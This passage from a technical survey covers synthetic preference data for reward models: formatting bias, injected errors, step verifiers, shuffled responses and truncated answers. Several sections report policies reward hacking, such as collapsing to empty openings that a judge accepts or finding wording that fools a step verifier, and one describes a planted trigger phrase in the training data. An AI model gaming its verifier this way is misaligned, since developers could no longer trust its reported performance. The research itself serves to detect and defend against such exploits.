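Formatting is the easiest of these features to edit, because a program can remove bold type or list markers and leave every word in place. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used such edits in *From Lists to Emojis* to test how little data can give a reward model a preference for formatting. They removed all pairs containing bold type or lists from a dataset, then added a few in which the formatted version of a text was labelled better than the unformatted one. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs for each format. The two texts in each pair differed only in formatting, so a neutral model would prefer each version half the time.

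| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version preferred (bold pairs added) | List version preferred (list pairs added) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The unfiltered dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% at most about 100. Zhang and colleagues also measured preferences for emojis, which GPT-4 Turbo favoured in 87% of pairs, but they did not try to implant this preference.

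Policies then learned to exploit the implanted preferences. Training with PPO, or with repeated rounds of DPO on fresh samples, increased the use of bold type and lists more than a single round of DPO did. Deleting every formatted pair, 57% of the training data, brought the reward model close to neutral but lowered its accuracy on difficult chat prompts from 71.4% to 64.4%.

The result is encouraging because a few hundred edited pairs can clearly change a reward model, but that few can also do harm. If an editor model tends to add bold type to the responses it makes worse, the reward model could learn to penalise bold type, even if these pairs make up less than 1% of its training data. Pairs made to correct one bias can also leave another unchanged or make it worse. Zhang and colleagues found that the OffsetBias reward model preferred lists in 84% of pairs, compared with 68.5% for the model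 it was built from.

The number of pairs needed probably depends on what the other data contain. Zhang and colleagues had removed all the ordinary pairs that could have contradicted the new preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models that had already learned from many pairs in which people chose the structured response, and 750 edited pairs lowered the skew for structure by only 10 points. In their controlled pairs, people and reward models both preferred the structured version about nine times out of ten. The reward models therefore had no fault to correct on most of those questions, and a developer who checked the human rate first could have left structure out of the training set.

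## Injected factual and reasoning errors as hard negatives

Injecting an error usually gives an edited pair a more reliable label than adding mild flattery does, because readers rarely disagree about a wrong multiplication but could not agree on whether the flattery made a response worse. The correct and corrupted texts are also almost identical, which affects what a reward model learns from the pair.

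Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features. Training on a pair changes the weights in proportion to

sigmoid(−gap) × (features of the better response − features of the worse response)

where the gap is the better response's lead in score. If the better response is one unit more accurate, longer, clearer and better formatted, all four weights rise equally, and accuracy accounts for only a quarter of the increase in the gap. If the two responses differ only in one wrong number, the whole change goes to accuracy. The first factor favours hard negatives too. As with the easy pairs that developers filter out, it is close to zero when the reward model already ranks the pair correctly with confidence, as it may if the worse response is obviously bad.

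All this assumes that the reward model has some feature for accuracy. To a model that can't multiply, 42 and 44 are only different numbers. Such a model can't detect anything that the right answers to different problems have in common, so the updates from different pairs tend to cancel out and the loss stays near 0.693. With only a few pairs, the model can memorise them, which lowers the loss without teaching it arithmetic. A hard negative is therefore most useful when the reward model can already detect the error but gives it too little weight.

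### Kinds of error

| Error | Correct text | Corrupted text | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered entity or number | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | Reference work |
| False citation | "By the Pythagorean theorem, the side is 5." | "By Euler's Third Theorem, the side is 5." | Literature search |
| Dropped condition | "If x is not 0, divide both sides by x." | "Divide both sides by x." | Trying x = 0 |
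| Wrong arithmetic | "14 × 3 = 42" | "14 × 3 = 44" | Calculator |
| Invalid inference | "Squares are rectangles. This is a square, so it is a rectangle." | "Squares are rectangles. This is a rectangle, so it is a square." | Logic prover |
| Code bug | A loop runs while i < n | The loop runs while i <= n | Running tests |

False citations are hard to check because failing to find a source is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist, and the claim it supports may still be true. They matter because policies learn to invent sources when a reward model gives higher scores to confidently stated details, as one of the two proxies in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* did. A dropped condition is easy to overlook because every sentence left in the corrupted text may be true.

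### One wrong multiplication, two sets of labels

A shop sells pens at $3 each. A customer buys 14 and has a voucher for $5 off, so the price is $37. An editor changes the product of 14 × 3 from 42 to 44, and either carries the error through to a final price of $39 or leaves the rest of the solution unchanged.

| Version | Step 1 | Step 2 | Final answer | Final-answer label | Label for step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
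| Original | 14 × 3 = 42 | 42 − 5 = 37 | $37 | correct | correct |
| Error carried through | 14 × 3 = 44 | 44 − 5 = 39 | $39 | wrong | wrong |
| Error left inconsistent | 14 × 3 = 44 | 42 − 5 = 37 | $37 | correct | wrong |

A verifier that checks final answers should score the original and the inconsistent version as a tie, but a verifier that checks steps, or a general reward model meant to value sound reasoning, should score the inconsistent version lower.

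Step 2 is harder to label. When the error is carried through, 44 − 5 = 39 follows from step 1 but gives the wrong price. In the inconsistent version, 42 − 5 = 37 gives the right price but doesn't follow from step 1. A developer can label steps by whether they follow from the previous step or by whether they are true, but mixing the two rules produces contradictory labels. Marking only the first error avoids the choice, because that error is in step 1 in both versions.

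Published step verifiers, usually called *process reward models*, differ on this point. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two in *Reward Under Attack*. Skywork's verifier estimates the chance of success at each step, and the solution gets the score of its last step. Qwen's checks for the first error, and the solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. A perfect verifier of Skywork's kind could give the inconsistent version a high score because the solution ends at $37, but a perfect verifier of Qwen's kind would give it a low one.

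The two corrupted versions also train different skills. A verifier can find the inconsistency by comparing 44 with the 42 on the next line, without multiplying anything. When the error is carried through, there is no contradiction, so the verifier has to do the multiplication. A policy that makes a real mistake usually continues from it, so developers who want to catch such mistakes need many pairs in which the error is carried through.

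### When the injection fails

An editor asked to inject an error doesn't always make the response worse. In a word problem about buying discounted pens, for example, it may change only the pens' colour, which doesn't affect the answer. If the original solution contains the error 14 × 3 = 44, the editor may accidentally correct it by changing 44 to 42. Or it may leave the 44 and change the discount, so that both solutions are wrong but the original is still labelled as better.

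Comparing final answers with a known solution catches the last two failures if the developer checks both the source and the edited copy. It can't confirm an error that leaves the final answer right, as in the inconsistent version. It also can't guarantee that every step of a source with a right answer is sound. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) treat all steps of a solution with a correct final answer as correct, because most of them are.

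Test results can mislabel code, because a program can fail a test without containing a logic error. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) collected 120 pairs of hardware-design modules, each with one module that passed its simulation tests and one that failed. In six pairs, the failing module was equivalent to the passing one and failed only because of how the simulator handled details such as delays. These six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that 12 language models had apparently missed. A verifier trained on such pairs would learn to reject working code. Code with a real bug can also pass if the tests never exercise the bug.

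In formal logic, a prover can directly confirm that an injected error is a real one. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, build a correct chain of logical steps, corrupt one step and recompute everything after it. For most error types, a prover then tests whether the corrupted conclusion still follows from the earlier steps. If it does, the edit was harmless and they discard the example. They then translate both chains into ordinary language, using the same names and background so that the wording differs as little as possible. However, few real questions come with a formal version, and Chi and Wang acknowledge that their error templates may not cover the mistakes language models make in open-ended reasoning.

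For ordinary text, a second language model is usually used to check that the edit introduced an error. Another option is to test whether an error is possible before asking for it. In *FG-PRM*, Li, Luo and Du (2024) first ask a language model whether a step contains what the error requires, such as a calculation for an arithmetic error or a real-world fact for a factual one. This prevents some pointless edits but doesn't confirm that the edited step is wrong.

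### Step verifiers trained on typed errors

Li and colleagues sort errors into six types: contradicting the question, contradicting an earlier step, ignoring an instruction, miscalculating, misstating a fact and fabricating one. They took 700 training problems from each of two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (school problems) and MATH (harder ones), and had Llama-3-70B write wrong steps of each type, which gave 12,000 examples per dataset. They trained a separate verifier for each type and combined the six scores to choose among 64 solutions per problem.

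| How the solution was chosen | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 88% | 48% |
| One verifier, human-labelled steps | 90% | 53% |
| One verifier, synthetic errors without types | 90% | 54% |
| One verifier, synthetic errors with types | 90% | 54% |
| Six verifiers, one per type | 93% | 58% |

Synthetic errors thus did about as well as the much smaller set of human labels. Li and colleagues credit the further gain to the error types, but it may come from combining six models, since a single verifier that learned all six types did no better than one that learned none (fourth row). They attribute the single verifier's weakness to imbalanced data, which made it predict "no error" too often. Training six verifiers on the same untyped data would show whether combining models is enough to produce the gain.

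Removing the calculation verifier caused the largest losses, 4 points on GSM8K and 5 on MATH, while removing the one for ignored instructions caused losses of 1 and 2. The losses from removing each of the six verifiers add up to 16 points on GSM8K, but the whole system beats choosing the most common answer by only 5, so they don't measure each verifier's separate contribution. The calculation verifier was surprisingly weak, and a calculator would do better on simple sums. Even on synthetic errors like those in its training data, only 41% of the steps it flagged were miscalculations, and it found 55% of the miscalculations present.

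Chi and Wang used their logic examples to train verifiers that choose among eight solutions to a reasoning problem. Average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1% with Llama and from 56.7% to 61.5% with Qwen. The best alternative verifiers, trained on other step-by-step data, did almost as well, reaching 57.5% and 61.0%.

Learning to detect invalid logic carried over only weakly to mathematics. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier finds the first error in a mathematical solution, the Llama verifier's average F1 score (which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, with a maximum of 100) rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. A verifier in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), trained on labelled solutions that language models had written without deliberate errors, scored 69.5. The two verifiers have different base models, and the Llama verifier's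 training here included no mathematics, so the comparison is weak evidence about injected errors in general. It does show that learning to detect invalid logic does not replace the need for examples from the target subject.

A fixed set of errors may also become too easy as the verifier improves. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train the editor alongside the verifier. The editor gains a point when it writes a wrong step that the verifier accepts, gets nothing when the verifier catches the error, and loses a point when the step is still correct. Half of the verifier's training data are correct steps, and the rest are errors from current and earlier versions of the editor.

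Juneja and colleagues report that models guided by the verifier are on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than those guided by the strongest other step verifier. With their five mathematics benchmarks weighted equally, the gains over the main competing method range from 1.8 to 2.9 points across four models. The method relies on a program that decides whether a step is wrong by comparing its wording, names, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. If this program mistakes an unusual but valid step for an error, the editor is rewarded whenever the verifier rightly accepts the step. The editor could then learn to write more such steps, and the verifier would learn to reject them.

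### Training the policy on injected errors

Developers can also use the pairs to train a policy directly with DPO, but training on near-identical texts can make the correct one less likely. The DPO loss depends only on how the two texts' probabilities change relative to each other, so it can fall while both probabilities drop. When the texts share almost every word, lowering the probability of the wrong one easily lowers that of the correct one too. Xu and colleagues therefore add a term that raises the probability of the correct text whenever it drops below its starting value.

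One method has the policy inject errors into its own correct solutions by changing about ten tokens per step. The policy is then trained on one to three of these edited steps per problem, plus an ordinary pair of one correct and one incorrect solution. Accuracy on MATH rose from 52.2% to 59.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 policy, compared with 55.8% for a method that requires error annotations from GPT-4. For the 72-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose only from 68.8% to 69.8%, while the GPT-4-based method reached 70.8%.

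On a small set of competition problems, the large policies solved no more than before. Xu and colleagues explain that failures on such hard problems don't come from small slips. Injected slips can teach a policy to execute a plan more carefully, but they contain no information about how to find a better one.

### A reward model for tutors

A good tutor needs more than correct facts and reasoning. If a student calculates 6 × 9 + 2 as 99, a reply that only gives the answer, 56, is accurate but teaches little. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, therefore combined factual errors with edits to teaching quality. They first asked people to compare tutor replies and used the discussion to rank the qualities that mattered. Accuracy came first, followed by identifying the mistake and guiding the student step by step.

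Claude Sonnet 4 then edited existing replies. It improved weak ones in one respect at a time, for example by making them address the student's actual misunderstanding, and degraded good ones by adding factual errors, revealing the answer or making them less clear. The researchers cut the number of comparisons with factually wrong or generally poor replies from 52,540 to 854, which left 11,346 training pairs. Two people who checked samples agreed with 97% and 92% of the labels.

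The table shows how often the resulting reward models agreed with people on 414 pairs. "Rated replies" are pairs ranked by a weighted sum of existing human ratings.

| Training data | Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Gemma, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated replies | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Edited pairs only | 69% | 68% | 69% |
| Both | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Rated replies plus better-targeted versions | 74% | 69% | 68% |
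| Rated replies plus versions that identify the mistake better | 74% | 70% | 70% |

Edited pairs alone matched the human ratings, which is useful where ratings are scarce. The smallest model's 74% also beats the 64% of a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters. But the same additions changed the two larger models' results by at most one point. Petukhova and Kochmar also tested several other combinations on the same 414 pairs, where each result has a standard error of about two points, so the best result is probably partly luck. The two additions that stood out were both made by improving weak replies, so they are not evidence for injected errors in particular.

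### What step verifiers notice

Developers can also inject errors to test a finished verifier. Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o make eight kinds of edit to solutions or questions from ProcessBench. In its 2025 abstract, *Reward Under Attack* calls this auditing framework PRMProbe and the extended benchmark with the edits PRM-BiasBench. The table shows the average change in the score, which runs from 0 to 1.

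| Edit | Intended effect on the score | Qwen verifier | Skywork verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | none | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | none | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it more concise | none | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | none | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Attach the solution to another question | large fall | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | large fall | −0.85 | −0.45 |
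| Insert an unfounded assumption | large fall | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | large fall | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The changes in wording barely affected either verifier. Changed numbers and unfounded assumptions strongly affected Qwen's verifier but had much less effect on Skywork's. The result for mismatched questions is uncertain because the paper's text describes a strong effect on Skywork's verifier and almost none on Qwen's, the reverse of these averages.

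Skywork's scores may change little when unfounded assumptions are inserted partly because some of the insertions do not damage the solution. In one example, the added assumption is that two numbers are greater than 20. If no later step uses this assumption, the rest of the solution is still valid and there is little reason for the score to drop sharply. GPT-4o checked that the intended corruption was present, but people reviewed only pairs whose scores changed by more than 0.5. Harmless insertions would mostly produce smaller changes, so this review would miss most of them.

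Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current step verifiers detect fluency instead of checking reasoning. That seems too strong for Qwen's verifier, given its response to changed numbers. Their reinforcement learning experiments support the conclusion better. A policy trained against a smaller Skywork verifier reached scores above 0.8 while solving at most 4% of its problems, and one trained against Qwen's verifier collapsed into repeating an empty opening sentence. On new problems, the Skywork-trained policy raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, but rephrasing its solutions lowered the score to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had hardly changed their scores, at least with the larger Skywork verifier. A verifier that looks insensitive to wording in a static test can therefore still be exploited by a policy that searches for high-scoring wording.

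### From injected errors to natural ones

A deployed reward model has to catch the errors that policies make on their own. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested inserted and natural errors separately. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques code, mostly on programs in which paid reviewers had inserted subtle bugs. They asked the reviewers for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.

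People preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. Critics trained without inserted bugs did worse on both kinds, so training on inserted bugs did transfer to natural ones. But CriticGPT also learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A person had already noticed every natural bug in the test, which probably made these bugs easier to find than the ones reviewers miss.

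Mahmud's comparison controls for the difficulty of the program. For each of 42 hardware designs, 12 language models reviewed the same three modules: a correct one, one with a real bug written by a language model, and one with a small injected change. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 injected ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that an injected change often shows up as a single odd symbol, whereas a bug written by a language model sits in code that looks right.

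False alarms were a bigger problem than missed bugs, as the models rejected correct modules 325 times across the main test set but missed bugs 59 times. A verifier trained only on corrupted examples could reject correct modules even more often, so each corrupted example needs to be accompanied by its correct version, which an edited pair already includes.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found a much larger difference in reviews of software changes, where the F1 score (here on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.847 on synthetic bugs to 0.066 on real ones. The synthetic bugs were small, familiar and limited to one per example, and the real ones differed in all three ways. Unlike Mahmud's design, this comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of injection from other sources of difficulty.

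A plausible explanation for poor transfer is that developers inject the wrong kinds of error. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They studied the mistakes small models made when multiplying four-digit numbers and wrote a program to inject similar ones. Given 10,000 attempts, the program exactly reproduced at least 95% of each model's natural errors. They then trained the models to announce and correct injected errors in their working.

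The skill still transferred badly from injected errors to natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma recognised 83% of injected errors but only 20% of natural ones, although the program had reproduced 99% of Gemma's natural errors. Qwen recognised 100% of injected errors and 78% of natural ones, but it corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the injected ones. On small Sudoku puzzles, Qwen recognised 94% of injected errors but only 8% of natural ones.

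Wu and colleagues conclude that an injector must also match the context in which a model makes each mistake. An injected error appears at a random point, often where the model would have calculated correctly and so gives the wrong number a low probability. A natural error appears where the model gave the wrong number a high probability. A model could therefore learn to treat low-probability numbers as errors, which would work on injected errors but fail on the model's own errors. These experiments trained models to correct themselves, and a separate verifier with different weaknesses might detect the same errors more easily. A verifier built from the same base model as the policy seems most at risk of missing them.

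The way an error arises may matter more than whether it looks realistic. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), people told synthetic bugs from real ones with only 55% accuracy, but that doesn't show that the two are equally useful for training. *RXSynth* (2026) points out that a program can contain a genuine defect and still be a poor training example if the surrounding code differs from real code. *BugPilot* (2025) has coding agents add features to existing software and collects the bugs they introduce by accident. Training on these bugs improved a bug-fixing agent by 2% more than training on deliberately injected bugs, with half as many examples.

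The same approach can be used for reward models, since a policy's own failed solutions are natural errors. These solutions make less precise pairs because two independent solutions differ in many ways. It therefore makes sense to use both natural and injected errors, as Xu and colleagues do. Injecting errors into the current policy's solutions is a compromise. In the *Cooper* experiments, training the verifier on such errors at every step kept the policy from exploiting it, even though a language model wrote the errors. But those experiments used math problems with checkable answers, where failed injections are comparatively easy to discard.

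## Truncated, off-topic and mismatched responses

A response can be fluent and accurate and still not answer the question. Ordinary preference pairs give reward models few examples of this, because both responses were attempts at the same prompt. The six reward models that Cai and colleagues tested mostly made the same choices without the prompt. Developers can create the missing examples by attaching a response to a different prompt or cutting it off before it reaches an answer. A short program can do either, without an editor model.

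### Shuffling responses between prompts

Liu and colleagues used shuffled responses to train RRM, short for "robust reward model". For each prompt in their dataset, they drew two other examples at random and borrowed the preferred and rejected responses from both. With the prompt's own two responses, that makes six texts and 15 possible pairs, of which 14 are new. Three rules set the labels:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
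- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one is better.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, they tie.

Eight of the new pairs contain a response to the prompt and an off-topic response, and six are ties. In the eight, the response to the prompt is labeled as preferred, even if people originally rejected it and the off-topic response was preferred for its own prompt. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected response is still acceptable, since a language model usually wrote it for that prompt.

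Across the dataset, every response is chosen in four of these pairs, under its own prompt, and rejected in four, under other prompts. Any feature of the text alone, such as bold type or a stock opening, is therefore equally common among chosen and rejected responses. This is true even of features nobody has thought of, which is the method's main advantage over editing one feature at a time.

The 700,000 original pairs would yield 9.8 million new ones, most of them too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues scored a random half with an ordinary reward model and kept the pairs where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. About a third of the scored pairs passed, which brought the total to 2.4 million including the original data. In the final data, preferred responses were shorter on average than rejected ones, probably because the ordinary model made most of its mistakes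 on long off-topic responses and the filter kept those pairs.

### Better chat, weaker reasoning

The table compares two reward models built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Difficult chat | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

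The largest gain is in difficult chat, where many of the worse responses answer a similar but different instruction. The shuffled pairs teach a model to make a similar distinction. Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code suffer less from artifacts, which would explain why reasoning didn't improve, but not why it fell by four points. The original pairs make up only 29% of the new training data, and the rest mostly teach relevance, which doesn't help to choose between two solutions to the same problem. A version with 2 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with difficult chat rising from 42.54% to 49.01% and reasoning falling from 72.30% to 70.08%.

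The next table shows AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4, with average response length in characters.

| Use of the reward model | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | Ordinary | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 |
| Best-of-64 | RRM | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
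| DPO | RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
| DPO | RRM without ties | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |

In best-of-64 selection, RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 22 points and the uncorrected one by 5. Much of the 22-point gain therefore comes from the length correction, which favors shorter responses, but a higher uncorrected win rate with responses 41% shorter is a real improvement. With DPO, ODIN, which targets only length, scored about four points below RRM on the length-controlled win rate and six points below it on the uncorrected one. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores two-turn conversations out of 10, the ordinary reward model's policy scored 7.27, ODIN's 8.39 and RRM's 8.31.

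Leaving out the ties hardly changed the results, and the MT-Bench score rose to 8.44. Nearly all the benefit therefore seems to come from pairs in which a response to the prompt is preferred to an off-topic one.

### The planted phrase

Liu and colleagues tested whether RRM resists a shortcut it does not specifically target. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the original data and trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on the altered data. They then sampled 8 or 64 responses per prompt from a policy, added the phrase to a random 5% to 50% of them, and selected the response each reward model ranked highest.

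If 5% of responses contain the phrase, a reward model unaffected by it would pick a response containing it 5% of the time. A model that always chose a response with the phrase when one was available would do so 34% of the time from 8 responses and 96% of the time from 64, because a larger sample is more likely to contain at least one. RRM chose responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. Planting an emoji alongside bold type in the same way gave a similar result.

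This is good evidence that shuffling weakens unknown shortcuts on real prompts, because the test responses all answered their prompts. But the planted features were fixed strings that could appear under any prompt, which is the case the method handles best.

### A length bias that shuffling cannot see

Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim in their Proposition 3.2. It states that after training on the original and shuffled data, no causal arrow runs from prompt-independent artifacts to the preference. This does not follow, as a simple scoring rule shows:

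score = relevance × (quality + length)

Let relevance be 1 when a response belongs to the prompt and 0 when it doesn't. For example, of the two answers to "Why does bread rise?" from the flip test, A is long and repetitive (quality 1, length 3), and B is short and informative (quality 2, length 1).

| Prompt | Responses compared | Scores | Correct label | Does the rule agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
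| "What causes tides?" | A and B | 0 and 0 | tie | yes |
| "Why does bread rise?" | A and an answer about tides | 4 and 0 | A is better | yes |
| "Why does bread rise?" | B and an answer about tides | 3 and 0 | B is better | yes |
| "Why does bread rise?" | A and B | 4 and 3 | B is better | no |

The rule matches every label that shuffling adds but still ranks the padded answer higher. Only pairs like the one in the last row expose the bias, and shuffling adds none. The original data contain some, but most of them are labeled in favor of the longer response.

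The proof of the proposition relies on the artifact and the label being independent given both responses, and also independent given the quality signal. The first condition holds automatically if the responses determine the artifact. The shuffled labels may satisfy the second, but the original pairs remain in the data with their original labels, and length may still help predict those.

A neural network could easily learn to check relevance first and then reward length, since it has to combine information from the prompt and the response anyway. The experiments suggest that RRM did not simply do this, because the responses it scores highest became much shorter. It is not known how much length bias remains, but scoring padded copies of on-topic responses could measure it. The same objection applies to the ties on unrelated prompts in Srivastava and colleagues' training data. To rule out that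 a model only checks relevance and then rewards length, developers need pairs in which both responses fit the prompt.

Flattery is a further difficulty because much of it depends on the prompt. "What a superb question!" can open any response, so shuffling can balance it, but "You're right that houseplants clean the air" makes sense only after a user has said so. In the shuffled pairs, a response with that sentence is preferred to every off-topic alternative, and the words it repeats from the prompt are the easiest sign that it matches the prompt. Shuffling could therefore strengthen a preference for echoing the user, one of the suspect features that *RewardExplainer* found. Liu and colleagues claim to remove only artifacts that don't depend on the prompt, so this is more a limit on what the method can correct than a mistake in their argument.

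Safety poses the opposite problem, because whether a text is harmful may not depend on the prompt. The rules rank a harmful response to the given prompt above a harmless response to a different prompt, and treat the two as equal when the prompt is unrelated to both. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing such pairs with a safety model or AI feedback. Their larger reward model still gained five points on the safety part of RewardBench, while the smaller one's score stayed level.

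### Near misses

Randomly chosen responses are usually easy to reject. The table lists responses to prompts other than "How do I boil an egg so the yolk stays soft?" and the clue that each one is mismatched to that question.

| The response answers | Clue that it doesn't fit |
|---|---|
| "What causes tides?" | Its subject |
| "How do I fry an egg?" | The cooking method |
| "How do I boil an egg so the yolk turns firm?" | The boiling time |

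A reward model can reject the answer about tides by comparing a few words, but rejecting the last one requires the information that ten minutes is too long for a soft yolk. Near misses like this are hard negatives for relevance, just as answers with a single wrong number are hard negatives for accuracy.

Shen, Chen and colleagues introduced an early test of this ability, called Contrast Instructions, in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023). According to Liu and colleagues, it showed that reward models become inconsistent when a similar instruction or response replaces the original. Shen and colleagues proposed two remedies, adding training data and retrieving related examples at scoring time.

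*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) used near misses to train a judge without human preference labels. A language model answers a similar instruction, and that answer becomes the worse response to the original, as in OffsetBias's off-topic method. The OffsetBias reward model's accuracy on difficult chat prompts rose by about 16 points with 8,504 synthetic pairs, compared with 14 points for RRM with about 1.7 million. Near misses may therefore improve accuracy more per pair, although the two experiments used different base models and OffsetBias also included other kinds of fault.

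Near misses can also expose the scoring rule that shuffling leaves intact. Suppose a long answer to "Why does bread go stale?" has a quality of 2 and a length of 3, and the reward model gives it a relevance of 0.8 to "Why does bread rise?" It scores 0.8 × (2 + 3) = 4, which is higher than the correct answer B's score of 3. Training on this pair has to lower the weight on length or make the model better at recognising the mismatch. If the model only gets better at recognising the mismatch, the relevance falls to zero and the length bias remains.

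A developer can use both prompts to make two pairs from the same two responses, with each response preferred under its own prompt. No feature of the responses alone can then predict the label, even within these two pairs. Shuffling achieves this balance only across the whole dataset, and the difficulty filter can upset it.

When the rejected response is an answer to a different prompt, the label becomes less certain the closer that prompt is to the original. A good answer to "How do I boil an egg?" may give times for soft and firm yolks, which also answers "How do I boil an egg with a soft yolk?" Different instructions can share an answer, so checking that the instructions differ is not enough. In mathematics, a developer can change the numbers in a problem and compute whether the answer changes. For open questions, someone has to check the response against the original prompt, and a judge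 model that still needs training on near misses is a poor choice for this.

### Openings accepted as answers

Researchers noticed truncated responses when a training run failed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the run in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, with a much larger Qwen model as the verifier. The verifier used the question and a reference answer to classify each response as correct or incorrect. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of the policy's responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and the verifier accepted about 90% of all its responses as correct.

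The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten responses that contain no answer. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were openings such as "Solution", including translations into Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five sets covering mathematics and general knowledge.

To train a more resistant verifier, they started from 160,000 existing examples of responses labelled correct or incorrect. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. In a typical one, the model wrote that "we need to find the mode, median, and average" of some donations. They labelled all 20,000 sentences "incorrect". These examples have yes-or-no labels and are not preference pairs, but the label is likewise determined by the corruption, in this case the cut.

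The researchers called the resulting verifiers Master-RM. The table shows how often different judges accepted the ten empty responses. The worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one set of questions.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% |
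| The same, trained on the 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 first sentences added (Master-RM) | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion, trained on all 180,000 (Master-RM) | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Ordinary verifier training accounted for most of the drop in accepted empty responses, and adding first sentences to the training data removed about nine tenths of the acceptances that remained. Nearly all of that further improvement was on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, where the average acceptance rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the three mathematics sets, the verifier trained without first sentences already accepted at most 0.1% of empty responses on average.

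None of the ten test responses appeared in the added training data. The verifier also rejected a lone colon and foreign words for "solution", which suggests it learned something more general than a list of English openings. The added sentences did not make it too strict. Its agreement with human judgements was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and its accuracy on a difficult verification benchmark was 84.4% with them and 82.5% without.

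Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own answer, ignoring the response. In support of this idea, removing the question from the judge's instructions cut the large Qwen model's average error from 87.6% to 0.0% on school mathematics problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning. Leaving out the question is a simple alternative to new training data when a response can be checked against the reference alone. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was less reliable and raised the smaller Qwen model's average error from 12.6% to 40.4%.

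### Later tests of the remedy

This resistance extends only partly to responses less like the training data. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found that the published Master-RM still rejected the original openings, but it accepted at least one response from a much larger set of empty responses on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the dataset.

Even a small error rate can matter during reinforcement learning. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of imperfect verifiers and conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and repeat the error. In one experiment they describe, the verifier wrongly accepted any response containing a particular word, and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. So an average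 error of 0.1% is reassuring only if no single response causes most of the errors. The smaller Master-RM erred most often on a lone colon, which it accepted as a response to 2.9% of the NaturalReasoning questions.

Gupta and Joshi also point out that researchers have tested the first-sentence remedy only on fixed sets of responses, not as a reward during training. The closest evidence comes from a judge fine-tuned on a broader mix of empty and wrong responses. With the original judge, 8 of 20 training runs collapsed into responses that the judge wrongly approved, and with the fine-tuned one none did. The policy in those runs had only half a billion parameters, and a new search still found empty responses that the fine-tuned judges wrongly approved 8.75% to 31% of the time.

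### Where to make the cut

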